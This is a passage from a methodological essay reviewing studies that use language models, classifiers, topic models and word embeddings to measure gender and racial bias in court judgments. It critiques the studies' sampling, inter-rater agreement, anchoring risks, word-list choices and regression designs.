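The assistants had missed some blatant examples, including a passage that called the defendant a "heartless schemer" and "queen of greed and evil". The published precision of 15% for emotions is therefore too low, since it counts as errors the 16 flags that the lawyers upheld. It is hard to say by how much, because the lawyers reread only the model's highest-scoring flags, and the others were probably right less often. No one reread the passages that the assistant and the model had both passed over, so any bias in them remains undetected.

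The lawyers did not uphold 57 of the model's 88 flags. They said that 22 of those passages had nothing to do with the theme, 13 were about somebody other than the defendant, 12 were neutral questions or statements of fact, and 8 needed more context. In the other 2, a defence lawyer was arguing against the stereotype. The lawyers also noticed subtle differences of tone. They thought "she now goes and has another baby" was judgmental about the woman, but "She has another baby" was not.

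The "bad mother" theme was hard to define. When a woman is on trial for killing her own child, the evidence itself makes her look like a bad mother, and some of the lawyers thought it fair for a prosecutor to present that evidence. The lawyers debated where fact ended and value judgment began, and left 5 of the 26 passages undecided. They then created a separate category for facts about the killing of a defendant's child. They also added "remorseless" as a subcategory of emotions after seeing how often the assistants had missed descriptions of a woman who showed no remorse.

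The lawyers valued the model for this reason. One said that the model's disagreement with the earlier reader "helps remind me that I may have my own biases". Several thought its output would help train new readers.

Wen-Yi and colleagues conclude that replacing the experts would be both unrealistic and undesirable. Their claim that it would be unrealistic is dated. They used LEGAL-BERT partly because earlier studies had found that prompted LLMs did badly on legal tasks, and for privacy reasons they tried GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on only a few paraphrased snippets. Their claim that it would be undesirable does not depend on how good the model is, because the experts were still working out what they meant by bias while they read. A model that perfectly reproduced their first set of labels would have given them no reason to change those labels.

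The three lawyers who made the final decisions had all defended people in capital cases. A panel that included a former prosecutor might have drawn the line between fact and value judgment differently.

### Measuring agreement between readers

If two or more people had labelled each transcript, the researchers could have measured how much the labels depended on the reader. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading for this when bias is rare. Two readers who each marked 0.3% of sentences at random would agree on 99.4% of them. The usual remedy is a kappa statistic:

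κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is used for three or more readers. Its *P*ₒ is the share of reader pairs that agree, averaged over the passages.

Suppose three people read 100 passages. They all mark 6 as biased and all pass 84. Of the other 10, 6 get one "biased" label each and 4 get two. Each unanimous passage counts as full agreement, and each split passage counts as one third, because one of the three pairs of readers agrees. Observed agreement, *P*ₒ, is therefore 93.3%. The readers gave 32 "biased" labels out of 300, so the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is 0.107² + 0.893², or 80.9%, and kappa is about 0.65. Researchers often consider such a value respectable, yet all three readers saw bias in only 6 of the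 16 passages that at least one of them marked.

Researchers have to calculate kappa before the readers discuss their differences. The readers can meet and agree on one label for each passage, but their agreement then doesn't show whether three other people would have chosen the same label.

### Victim-blaming in English and Welsh family judgments

The campaign group Right to Equality (2026) announced at the launch of its family courts campaign in June that 72.5% of the judgments it had analysed contained victim-blaming by a judge. The figure comes from the 91 judgments that Hayton and colleagues labelled for the group. The company herEthical AI used the project to train and test its classifier, ViDA (Victim-Blaming Detection and Analysis).

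Human readers produced the published figures. ViDA was still in development, and the readers went through every judgment, confirming, rejecting or correcting its suggestions and adding what it had missed. The figures are easy to mistake for the software's own work because the press had already credited software with similar findings. The Guardian's *Family court judges use victim-blaming language in domestic abuse cases* (2024) attributed them to an "AI analysis of judgments and appeals".

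The readers used a taxonomy of seven themes and fourteen sub-themes from herEthical AI. *Discrediting*, for example, means implying that a woman's account is untrue because she did not act as people expect a victim to. *Behavioural blame* means holding her responsible because of what she did or failed to do, and *trivialisation* means playing down the harm. The readers also rated each instance as obvious, moderate or subtle.

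For a pilot, the team collected 22 judgments. They knew that six contained victim-blaming and suspected that five more did, and they drew the other eleven at random from a search for domestic-abuse cases. They then removed five unsuitable judgments, leaving 17. For the main study, they searched the National Archives for judgments from 2020 to 2025 that mentioned domestic abuse, domestic violence, rape or sexual assault. They excluded the pilot cases and 27 others they already knew well, which left 337. They reviewed 91 of these.

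| | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 17 | 91 |
| Instances by judges and other court professionals | 240 | 530 |
| Instances per judgment | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Obvious | 133 (55.4%) | 32 (6%) |
| Moderate | 58 (24.2%) | 167 (31.5%) |
| Subtle | 49 (20.4%) | 331 (62.5%) |

The pilot judgments had about 22 times as many obvious instances per judgment as those in the main study. Anyone who estimated the state of the family courts from well-known cases would be badly wrong, and removing such cases from the main study was a sensible precaution.

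### Which judgments the readers covered

In one part of their report, Hayton and colleagues say the 91 judgments were randomly selected. In another, they say they read the judgments in the order the labelling software displayed them, until they ran out of time. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Alarming prevalence’ of victim blaming in family courts, warn researchers* also describes the selection as random. The discrepancy may not matter if the display order was arbitrary, but if the software sorted judgments by date, court or relevance to the search terms, the first 91 could differ from the rest. A random sample of this size would give a margin of error of roughly 63% to 81%.

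The pool of judgments was also unusual, because the courts publish only a small fraction of family judgments. Many of those in the study were appeals or international child-abduction cases from the High Court. Hayton and colleagues think their figures probably understate the problem, since judges may word a judgment more carefully when they expect to publish it. But appeals are a selective group of cases and could inflate the figures.

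Appeal judges may also quote a lower court's victim-blaming to condemn it, as Russell did. The readers used a "paraphrased" label when a judge restated an earlier judge's remarks, but the published totals do not separate these remarks from a judge's own words. The totals therefore do not show how many of the 66 judgments behind the 72.5% would remain if paraphrased remarks were excluded.

It is also unclear what the figure of 66 counts. The summary describes these as judgments containing at least one instance of "judicial" victim-blaming, while the conclusion refers to "some form" of it. The readers also labelled 185 remarks by other people, such as ex-partners, police officers and social workers, so the second description could include judgments in which no judge blamed a victim. Family Law's *Right to Equality’s Scratching the Surface* gave the share of judgments with victim-blaming as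 74%, but that appears to be the share of instances that came from court professionals.

### What the readers counted as victim-blaming

Some of the labelled passages are as bad as anything in *JH v MF*. In one case, a mother feared returning to Latvia because the father had threatened to murder her. The judge remarked that "most would-be murderers are unlikely to be constrained" by the distance between the two countries, and that the father could easily travel to England. In another, a mother had asked the father to stop during painful sex, and the judge referred to his conduct as "behaviour in the bedroom".

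Other labels are much more debatable. The readers marked a judge's statement that a mother accepted she had not reported the abuse to the police, but the statement may only record an agreed fact. They marked a comment that the father was calmer and the mother "a little more emotional" when giving evidence, although the judge added that this reflected their personalities more than the quality of what they said. They also marked a judge's praise for a mother's "conspicuously child centred decision", because they thought it implied that her other decisions were not child centred.

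Hayton and colleagues' answer is that they are concerned with subtle and systemic patterns, and that labelling the language in a judgment does not necessarily criticise the decision. A neutral phrase can be harmless by itself and still belong to a habit of treating women's accounts with suspicion. But counting a harmless phrase as an instance of victim-blaming assumes the habit that the count is supposed to demonstrate. Because 62.5% of instances were rated subtle, the total depends heavily on how readers treat such phrases.

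A similar problem affects discrediting, the most common category, with 233 instances. When parents give opposite accounts, a judge often has to decide whom to believe and explain why. The judge may disbelieve a mother because she waited to report a rape, which relies on a myth, or because documents contradict her, which may be ordinary fact-finding. Both can look like an attack on her credibility, and a reader needs the evidence as well as the judgment to tell them apart.

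A comparison with fathers would help, but the taxonomy covers only language about people who say they are victims. Hayton and colleagues report, without giving counts, that judges were far more likely to describe women as "emotional" and that they scrutinised mothers while excusing fathers. In a stronger design, readers would label every favourable or unfavourable assessment of either parent's credibility. *The Perfect Victim* (2023), a study of Israeli judgments on sexual violence, does part of this by grading judges' attitudes to a victim's credibility on an eight-level scale.

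### Whether the readers were independent

In the pilot, three readers separately labelled the same passages, and the team calculated Fleiss' kappa. The readers then met weekly with an independent adjudicator to settle their differences. This was better practice than in the Brazilian or American study, but Hayton and colleagues do not publish the kappa score, which matters more than any other figure in a study where most instances are subtle. They also describe the passages labelled by three readers as a subset of the data, so some of the 530 instances apparently depend on fewer than three people.

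The readers worked for the campaign that commissioned the study. One of them, Hazel Sayer, also co-wrote the taxonomy, which the report lists as an unpublished manuscript. Legal Futures' *Start-up uses AI to highlight ‘victim blaming’ in justice system* names her as a founder of herEthical AI. The labels may still be right, and people who know domestic abuse well may notice things that others miss. But the same small group defined victim-blaming, looked for it and helped to build the tool. An outside team, including family lawyers who doubt that the problem is widespread, could label a random sample of the same judgments. Agreement between the two teams would be much better evidence that the labels are right.

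In the main study, ViDA had also highlighted possible victim-blaming before the readers began, which creates a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion already seen. A reader may accept a doubtful passage as victim-blaming because it is highlighted, and may pay less attention to a page without highlights. The readers found more victim-blaming than ViDA did, so they were not simply following it, but they may still have labelled some passages differently than they would have in an unmarked copy.

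Anchoring would also make the model look better than it is. Suppose a set of judgments contains 100 instances of victim-blaming, and a model highlights 60 passages, 50 of them correctly. Its precision is 83% and its sensitivity is 50%. Readers who see the highlights accept the 50 correct ones and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, and find 35 of the 50 instances the model missed. The model's precision then appears to be 90% and its sensitivity 61% when measured against the readers' 89 labels.

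Neither study measured this effect. The American lawyers avoided much of it because they did not know which side had flagged a passage. They rejected 45 of the model's 88 flags outright. Hayton and colleagues could have tested for it by hiding the highlights in a random half of the judgments and comparing how many instances the readers found in each half.

### How accurate ViDA was

Hayton and colleagues report that ViDA had a precision of 85% and a sensitivity of 52% on passages whose labels three readers had agreed on. The 65% they call accuracy is the F1 score. They do not give the size of the test set, but they say ViDA missed 42 instances, which at 52% sensitivity implies about 88 in total. ViDA would then have found about 46 of these and raised about 8 false alarms. With so few examples, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 42% to 62%, and the true precision from 73% to 92%.

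Hayton and colleagues conclude that ViDA caught most of the obvious victim-blaming, because only 4 of the 42 instances it missed were obvious. That doesn't follow unless we know how many of the 88 instances in the test passages were obvious. If the passages resembled the pilot, about 49 were, and ViDA caught more than 90% of them. If they resembled the main study, only about five were, and ViDA missed nearly all of them. The passages seem more likely to have come from the pilot, since three people labelled all of it. If so, the 85% precision comes largely from judgments that the team had picked for their victim-blaming, and it would probably be lower on ordinary judgments.

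ViDA also flagged something in 73% of 249 judgments, close to the readers' 72.5%. The similarity is weak evidence that the model works, because a tool that missed ten judgments with victim-blaming and wrongly flagged ten others would also produce the right total. The 249 include the 91 that the readers had labelled with ViDA's highlights in view, and nobody had checked the model's results for the rest.

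Early results for a newer version of the model suggest that it flags at least one passage in over 95% of the judgments in which the readers found victim-blaming. It could do this and still miss about half of the instances, because it needs to flag only one per judgment. Judgments in the main study average about eight instances, if the 66 judgments contain all 530. A model that missed 48% of instances, with independent errors, would miss all eight less than 1% of the time, but it would miss a judgment with a single instance 48% of the time. The 95% figure also doesn't count clean judgments that the model flags, so a program that flagged every judgment would score 100%.

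On these figures, ViDA could help researchers choose which judgments to read first. It is not yet suitable for counting instances or comparing courts, because a court could appear to have improved if its judges blamed victims in subtler language.

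## Word patterns across large collections of judgments

In *Diversity on the bench*, an Australian team (Akand, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared what judges wrote about mothers and fathers in 2,530 family-court judgments from 2001 to 2021. The English study had not made this comparison. The team counted words rather than asking experts to label passages.

Counting words takes little effort and can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. But it picks up differences of every kind, and the researcher has to work out afterwards which are unfair.

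### Separating the judge's words from everyone else's

A family judgment can run to more than 100 pages and includes testimony, expert reports, statutes and lawyers' arguments as well as the judge's own views. The Australian team began with 3,157 cases, containing 351,140 paragraphs. They removed reproduced evidence, psychologists' reports and earlier decisions. They then used a language-processing program to find first-person pronouns and the subject of each verb, and kept only paragraphs with at least one sentence in which the judge appeared to speak as "I".

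This rule can exclude a judge's own opinions and include other people's. If a judge writes "The mother was evasive" in a paragraph without an "I", the rule excludes the remark. If a paragraph opens with "I turn to the mother's evidence" and then summarises her complaints about the father, her complaints may count as the judge's opinion. The team checked a random sample by hand but gave no error rate in their article. "Father say" and "mother say" are among the most distinctive word pairs in the results, which suggests that the rule let in a good deal of reported testimony.

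The researchers wanted passages about each parent's capacity to care for a child, which Australian courts must consider. They dropped cases that contained none of eight keywords, including "capacity", "able" and "skill". As they describe it, this filter removed whole cases rather than sentences, and "able" is a very common word, so much of the remaining text probably has little to do with parenting. Two of the themes the model later found concern appeals and breaches of court orders.

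The program then split the text into 102,847 clauses and sorted them by whom they were about. It found 21,137 that referred only to a woman and 23,315 that referred only to a man. The team discarded the other 57%, which mentioned both or neither. This removed "He is not as impressive a witness as is the mother", although a direct comparison is about the best evidence of how a judge weighs one parent against the other. It would also remove a clause such as "she says that he hit her".

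Finally, the team combined the remaining clauses about the mother in each case into one document and those about the father into another, producing 4,330 documents.

### How the topic model works

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of themes, and each theme as a list of words with probabilities. In a document that is 60% about money and 40% about school, each word has a 60% chance of coming from the money theme, where "income" is likely, and a 40% chance of coming from the school theme, where "holiday" is likely. The program is given only the words, so it infers the themes, and each theme's share of each document, that best explain them.

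A structural topic model also uses facts about each document. The Australian team used the parent's gender, the judge's gender, the combination of the two, and the year. In simplified form:

expected share of a theme = *a* + *b* × mother + *c* × female judge + *d* × (mother and female judge) + *e* × year

"Mother" is 1 for a document about a mother and 0 for one about a father, and the other terms work the same way. The number *b* is therefore the gap between mothers and fathers when the judge is a man, and *c* is the gap between female and male judges when the parent is a father.

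The researchers tried a range of numbers of themes, settled on 12, and named each one based on its typical words and their context. Eight themes differed by the parent's gender. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with a dash where the result was not statistically significant.

| Theme | Typical words | Mother rather than father | Female rather than male judge | Each later year |
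|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father's engagement | father, child, time | −15.7 | – | +0.1 |
| Decisions and care | mother, child, evidence | +16.1 | – | – |
| Marital property | wife, property, child | +8.7 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Child support | husband, income, pay | −9.1 | +3.3 | −0.2 |
| Evidence | evidence, accept, give | +1.4 | −1.1 | – |
| Co-parenting | child, school, care | −1.3 | +2.3 | −0.5 |
| Abuse and violence | child, risk, abuse | −1.1 | – | +0.3 |
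| Compliance with orders | order, make, application | +1.1 | – | +0.1 |

### The large gaps are mostly about the words "mother" and "father"

The four largest gaps occur in the themes whose most typical words are "father", "mother", "wife" and "husband". The team had used words like these to sort the clauses, so the model largely reproduced that sorting.

The distinctive phrases of the two parenting themes are nearly identical, except that one has "father" ("accept father", "father evidence", "father capacity") where the other has "mother" ("accept mother", "mother evidence", "mother capacity"). The combined share of these two themes differs by only 0.4 points between text about mothers and text about fathers, as does the combined share of the two financial themes. Akand and colleagues conclude that financial concerns are more important for fathers, because child support makes up 8.71% of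 the text and marital property 5.41%. But each theme appears in text about both parents, and the model's estimates show hardly any overall gap in attention to money.

There may still be a real difference in which financial questions come up. Judges seem to discuss wives' contributions to property and husbands' liability for child support. The researchers could have checked how much of this difference depends on the labels by replacing "mother" and "father" with "parent", and "husband" and "wife" with "spouse", before running the model.

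The other four gaps are between 1.1 and 1.4 points. The team counted a result as significant if it would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, a lenient threshold when testing 12 themes at once. If they had applied the usual 5% threshold and corrected for the 12 tests, only the gaps in the father, mother, wife and husband themes would have remained significant.

The differences between judges are also small, and may reflect the kinds of cases they heard. Male judges wrote more in a theme whose distinctive words include "appeal", "trial", "ground" and "error", and the researchers say they cannot suggest a reason. Male judges may have heard more of the appeals, since women are under-represented on most of Australia's higher courts. The model did not include the level of the court. It also did not account for individual judges, so a few prolific ones could have produced some of these gaps.

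Two of the published conclusions about judges fit poorly with the estimates. Akand and colleagues write that female judges pay more attention to mothers' finances, citing the themes of marital property and child support. The estimates support this for marital property, but on child support the extra 3.3 points for female judges apply to fathers. For mothers, the combined term subtracts 2.9, leaving 0.4. They also write that female judges pay more attention to the risk of harm to children, but their table of significant results lists no effect of the judge's gender on that theme.

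The trends are harder still to interpret because Parliament changed the law during the period. Reforms in 2006 promoted shared parenting and made protection from harm a primary consideration, and reforms in 2012 strengthened the expectation that courts would consider the effects of family violence. The violence theme grew by about 0.3 points a year, or six points over two decades, but this may be because judges followed the statute rather than because their views changed. Legislation also changes legal vocabulary. Australian law had earlier replaced "custody" with "residence" and "access" with "contact", and a model that compared judgments from before and after that change could classify the new terms as a new theme.

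UNSW's press release, *AI reveals gender bias in family courts*, reported that the gender gap in financial matters was narrowing. The model could not have shown this, because it estimated one yearly trend for both parents together. The press release also says that judges praised fathers for even limited involvement in childcare. The article's evidence for this comes from reading individual judgments. In one, the court accepted a father's explanation for rarely supervising homework, and in another it credited a father with the care his new wife provided. Both are good examples of a double standard, but nobody has counted how often such cases occur.

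### What a difference in wording shows

Judges may write differently about mothers and fathers because the parents' lives differ, because the evidence differs, or because the judges rely on stereotypes, but word counts alone cannot show which of these reasons apply.

Comparing how many times a judge mentions a subject for mothers and for fathers can suggest bias where there is none, and can also miss real bias. Suppose that 80 of 100 fathers and 40 of 100 mothers work full time. A judge who mentions working hours for every parent with a full-time job will mention them twice as often for fathers, although he applies the same rule to everyone. Another judge mentions working hours for all 40 mothers with full-time jobs, but for only half of the 80 fathers. His counts are equal, at 40 each, but he is twice as likely to mention working hours for a mother who works full time as for a father who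 does.

In Australia, most children live mainly with their mother after their parents separate, and mothers do more of the routine childcare before the separation. This could explain why the theme about fathers has so many phrases about spending time with the child. Akand and colleagues discuss this background, but they also suggest that mothers are held to a higher standard, because text about mothers contains slightly more on evidence and on compliance with court orders. However, a parent who has the child most of the time also has more opportunity to breach an order about contact, so the same pattern could appear even if judges treated both parents alike.

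To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare mothers and fathers in similar circumstances and with similar evidence. Judgments are a poor source for this because judges choose which facts to include, so court files would be better.

Finding no difference does not prove equal treatment either. *Heard or Halted?* (2025) applied a topic model with six themes to oral arguments in the US Supreme Court and found almost the same mix of themes for male and female advocates. But the themes were all variations on general "court talk" with no clear legal content, so they could not have revealed much. Topic models also ignore tone. If a judge praised fathers for helping with homework and criticised mothers for the same amount of help, the theme would take up the same share of the text for both.

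Newer methods group sentences by meaning instead of relying on word counts. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used one called BERTopic to find 251 themes in a collection of letters. In judgments, such a method could separate mentions of supervising homework from mentions of paying school fees, but an analyst would still have to decide what each theme means and whether a difference is unfair.

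### Measuring how close two words are

Word embeddings allow researchers to measure associations between particular words. The usual way to compare the lists of numbers for two words, called vectors, is by their cosine similarity:

cos(*v*, *w*) = (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

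Real embeddings often have 200 or 300 numbers per word, but two are enough for an example. Let "mother" be (3, 4), "father" (4, 3), "career" (1, 0) and "family" (0, 1). For "mother" and "family", the dot product is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 and the lengths are 5 and 1, so the similarity is 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.8.

| | career | family | career minus family |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| mother | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

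In this invented collection, "father" is closer to "career" and "mother" is closer to "family". The usual way to test for such a pattern is the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. It uses whole lists of words and calculates an effect size:

*d* = (average score of the male words − average score of the female words) / standard deviation of all the scores

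Suppose two male words score 0.3 and 0.1, and two female words score −0.1 and −0.3. The averages differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so *d* is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If every score were ten times smaller, *d* would still be 1.8. A large effect size therefore means the two lists separate cleanly, but the association may be weak.

In *Racial bias in legal language*, Rice, Rhodes and Nteta applied such tests to more than one million American appellate opinions. They found that African-American names were more often associated with unpleasant words, and European-American names with pleasant ones. *Racial Bias Trends in the Text of US Legal Opinions* (Jinturkar and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in nearly every region and period, based on over 6 million cases from 1860 to 2009.

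### Why standard word lists fail on case law

Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, argue that the standard word lists suit web pages better than judgments. They worked for the legal publisher Thomson Reuters and trained embeddings on more than 12 million American opinions.

Their first objection is to tests that use first names. These tests miss most of what a court says about a person, because a judgment usually gives the full name once and then switches to the surname or a pronoun. Opinions also name the judges, usually with their titles, and only 12.3% of the federal judges in the official records were women. A test could therefore link male names to professional words just because most judges were men.

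The second objection is to the words for good and bad. Courts seldom call anything "pleasant", but they often call an argument "erroneous" or "meritless". The researchers built new lists of positive and negative legal words, and of words for granting and denying requests. They tested these with gendered words such as "he" and "woman", with judges' first names, and with the standard first names. In their results, a positive number means the male list is closer to the favourable words.

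| | Pleasant or unpleasant | Positive or negative in law | Grant or deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | −0.197 | +0.089 | +0.457 |
| Judges' first names | −0.495 | −0.254 | +0.603 |
| Standard first names | +0.208 | −0.198 | +0.506 |

The published results differ on whether American courts write more favourably about men. Swapping one list of first names for another moves the "pleasant" result by 0.70 and reverses its sign, even though the published standard errors are about 0.01 or smaller. Those errors account for which words the researchers drew from a list, but not for the choice of list.

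The "grant or deny" results all point in the same direction, and Matthews and colleagues interpret them as a bias against women in legal outcomes. The word lists make the results weak evidence for this. "Affirm" is on the "grant" list and "vacate" is on the "deny" list, but a defendant loses when a conviction is affirmed and wins when it is vacated.

The legal lists have a similar problem. Most of the positive words, such as "cheerful", "obedient" and "nurturing", describe people, while most of the negative ones, such as "frivolous" and "untimely", describe arguments. A group could appear close to the negative list because its members often bring weak appeals without a lawyer, whatever the judge thinks of them as people. The researchers removed "manly" and "gentlemanly" for being too obviously gendered, but kept "nurturing".

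The choice of word list also affects the results for race. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were much closer than European surnames to the pleasant words, but also much closer to the negative legal words.

### How the definition of bias decides the result

Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, ran into the same difficulty with 6.7 million decisions. Eight employment words from the standard test, including "salary" and "office", were slightly associated with men, with a score of −0.03 (negative scores indicate bias against women). With only some of those words, the score was +0.013, a slight bias against men. Both scores are small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.07 across the 20,000 most common words.

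Baker Gillis then built lists from the judgments themselves. A program sorted sentences by whether they concerned men or women and picked the 250 words most typical of each. She grouped these 500 words by subject. The employment words now scored −0.19, about two and a half standard deviations from the average, and the family words scored +0.22, about three. The scores of all the words in a list also had the same sign, which she takes as evidence that her method is more reliable.

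The consistency comes largely from how Baker Gillis selected the words. She chose them because they appeared more often in sentences about one gender, then used the same judgments to measure whether they were close to words for that gender. Such selection can produce large scores even if the words share no theme. If 20,000 scores follow a bell curve, the highest 250 average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The comparison is rough because she selected on word frequency rather than on the final score, but it suggests that the second step adds little.

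Her first step found all the employment words on the male side and all the family words on the female side, a result the method did not guarantee. She defines gender bias as a measurable asymmetry in language about men and women, and this result fits that definition. If the definition required unfair treatment, the result would not be enough to establish bias, because it could just as well reflect that more of the men in these cases had jobs.

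Baker Gillis recognises this and looks for bias beyond the real differences in men's and women's lives. She compared the scores in five-year periods over the past century with women's participation in the workforce, and found that the asymmetry shrank at about the same rate as women entered paid work (R² of about 0.88 for employment words). But any two quantities that change steadily over a century will fit each other well, and the fit would also be close if judges were simply describing the people in front of them. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), an influential study of general American texts, uses agreement with census data to show that its embeddings capture social trends. In an audit of judges, the same agreement is a reason to suspect that the measure may be tracking society instead of the court.

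Even a well-chosen list can give unstable results if its words are rare. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) developed margins of error that reflect how much data there is for each word. They tested the method on a collection of twentieth-century American writing, measuring how close Asian surnames were to words for outsiders, such as "devious". The most common surnames gave an exaggerated result, probably because many belonged to historical figures such as Mao. When the researchers analysed each decade separately, they found no significant trend.

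Court studies are especially prone to this problem when they divide a collection by judge, decade or country. *Gender bias in legal corpora and debiasing it* (Sevim, Şahinuç and Koç, 2022) compared gender bias in legal texts from different countries, and Vallebueno and colleagues cite it as an example of using small collections without margins of error. With collections that small, a gap between two countries could come from a few dozen uses of one word.

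### Judges' sentiment towards social groups

In *Measuring Judicial Sentiment*, Ash, Chen and Galletta tried to measure how warmly judges write about 19 groups and institutions, including women, Black people, business and the police. They used the published opinions of the US Circuit Courts, the federal appeals courts below the Supreme Court, from 1961 to 2013. Their program gave a vector to every word and sentence. For each sentence, they calculated how similar it was to a group's words. They also calculated its sentiment, which was its similarity to positive words minus its similarity to negative ones. They multiplied the two numbers and added up the results for the case.

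The method measures whether negative language occurs near words for a group, but not whom the judge is criticising. A judge might condemn police officers for beating a Black man in a sentence with a similarity of 0.5 to the words for Black people and a sentiment of −0.4. The method multiplies the two, so the sentence contributes −0.2 and counts as coldness towards Black people. Cosine similarity can also be negative, so a gloomy sentence on an unrelated subject, with a similarity of −0.3 and a sentiment of −0.4, makes the case look 0.12 warmer towards the group.

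As many would expect, sentiment towards Black people was generally negative, and more so when all the judges on a panel were white, male, over 50 or appointed by Republican presidents. Strangely, all-male panels scored as warmer towards women than panels with a female judge, and all-Republican panels scored as warmer towards Democrats. The program ignored capital letters, so the score for "Democrat" may have included praise for democracy. Ash and colleagues suggest this is why sentiment towards Democrats improved over time. The result for women may arise because panels with a female judge describe discrimination and violence more fully, which would lower the score. The researchers advise caution in interpreting such evidence.

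They also compared the scores with surveys and found that, within a circuit, residents' feelings towards a group tended to become less positive when judges' measured sentiment towards it rose. They suggest that favourable rulings may provoke a public backlash. A measure that captured something other than sentiment could also produce this pattern, and the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations. *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (2024) uses related methods to measure the gender slant of individual judges.

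### From a pattern to an investigation

Word patterns are most useful for deciding which judgments to read. The Australian finding on court orders is worth following up this way, although the gap is only 1.1 points. Researchers could sample 100 cases in which a father accuses a mother of breaching an order and 100 in which a mother accuses a father, then record what the accused parent did, what excuse they gave, and whether the judge accepted it. If judges accepted the same excuse more often from fathers, that would be much stronger evidence of a double standard than any difference in vocabulary.

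## Randomly assigned judges and the link between language and rulings

Mothers and fathers come to court with different circumstances and evidence, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge treats them differently. Comparing judges with one another is easier if the court assigns cases at random, because two judges who each receive several hundred cases will then have about the same mix of strong and weak ones. If one grants 60% of the claims and the other 20%, differences between their cases cannot explain the gap.

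This comparison cannot show which judge is right, since both could be wrong in opposite directions. It also misses any prejudice that all the judges share, because replacing one judge with another would not change it.

### Comparing judges with a regression

According to *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2022), the US Circuit Courts draw three judges for each case from a pool of 8 to 40, and in recent years they have used a computer to do so. The courts adjust the draw for holidays and workloads. The legal scholars Chilton and Levy found signs of non-random panels in four of the circuits, which they attributed to scheduling rather than to judges choosing their cases.

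Ash and colleagues wanted to know whether judges whose writing links men with careers and women with families also rule differently. They call the strength of this link a judge's gender slant. In words, their basic equation is:

vote against women's rights = effect of slant + effects of the judge's other characteristics + baseline for the court and year + error

In symbols:

*V*ᵢⱼ = *βS*ⱼ + *γX*ⱼ + *δ* + *ε*ᵢⱼ

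*V* is 1 if judge *j* voted against expanding women's rights in case *i*, and 0 otherwise. *S* is the judge's slant, and *X* stands for characteristics such as gender, age, religion, law school and the party of the president who appointed the judge. *β* is the change in the probability that *V* is 1 when slant rises by one standard deviation. The baseline *δ* has a separate value for each court and year, because assignment is random only among judges who sit in the same court at the same time. Without *δ*, the equation would compare judges in Texas in 1975 with judges in California in 2005, who heard very different cases.

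### How gender slant is computed

The researchers trained a separate word embedding on each judge's majority opinions and calculated two directions in it. One is the average of ten male words, such as "he" and "mr", minus the average of ten female words, such as "she" and "ms". The other is the average of ten career words minus the average of ten family words. A judge's slant is the cosine similarity between the two directions. It is higher the more alike the directions are, and negative if the judge associates women with careers.

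The average slant was 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The two directions were therefore about 79 degrees apart for the average judge and about 71 degrees apart for a judge one standard deviation above the average. The association was weak, but it was positive for almost every judge.

The career list leans towards commercial words such as "company", "inc" and "corp". A judge who heard many disputes between firms run by men could therefore get a high slant score without having any particular view of women. Judges born before 1920 had more slant than those born after 1930, but they also served when fewer women had jobs, so some of the difference may come from the people in their cases.

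One judge's writing provides little text for training an embedding. The median judge wrote only 38 sentences containing both a female word and a family word, so the measure relies mostly on indirect similarities of context. To limit the influence of particular sentences, the researchers drew 25 random samples of each judge's sentences, with replacement, trained an embedding on each sample and took the median slant. They also checked whether each judge's male–female direction could distinguish common men's names from common women's names, and found that it often could not for judges with little text.

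They therefore set a minimum of 1.5 million words per judge, or 300 opinions of 5,000 words each. Only 139 of the roughly 1,000 judges who had served since 1890 met it, including 17 women. The main results do not hold consistently with a lower minimum. Because the method needs so much text to produce one number, it cannot assess a new judge or show whether an experienced one has changed.

Within this group the measure is fairly stable. The relation between slant and votes stayed much the same when the researchers used between five and fifteen words per list, or dropped any single career or family word. A law student also read pairs of opinions, one by a high-slant judge and one by a low-slant judge, all from cases decided in favour of women's rights. The student found less empathy for women in the high-slant opinions. Since the rulings went the same way, the difference was in the writing,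 although only one reader judged it.

### Slant, votes and the treatment of women judges

| Outcome | Average | Change when slant is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Judge votes against expanding women's rights | 60.5% | +4.2 points |
| Judge votes to reverse a trial judge | 15.7% for women, 18.0% for men | +1.0 point for women relative to men |
| Senior judge assigns the opinion to a woman | 38.3% | −1.7 points |
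| Opinion cites at least one woman judge | 38.3% | −1.0 point |

The first result is the most persuasive. With its margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 1.7 to 6.7 percentage points, and it is a little under a third of the gap between judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents. The estimate rose slightly, to 4.6 points, when the researchers left all gender-related cases out of the embeddings. Leaving those cases out guards against circularity, since a judge who argues against women's rights may use stereotyped language in doing so.

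Slant may partly measure general conservatism. Judges with more slant also voted more conservatively on other divisive subjects, such as campaign finance, but the link was about two-thirds as strong as for women's rights. Slant had no clear link to conservative voting in a random sample of all circuit cases. Its link to votes on women's rights remained after the researchers accounted for how conservatively each judge voted on other subjects.

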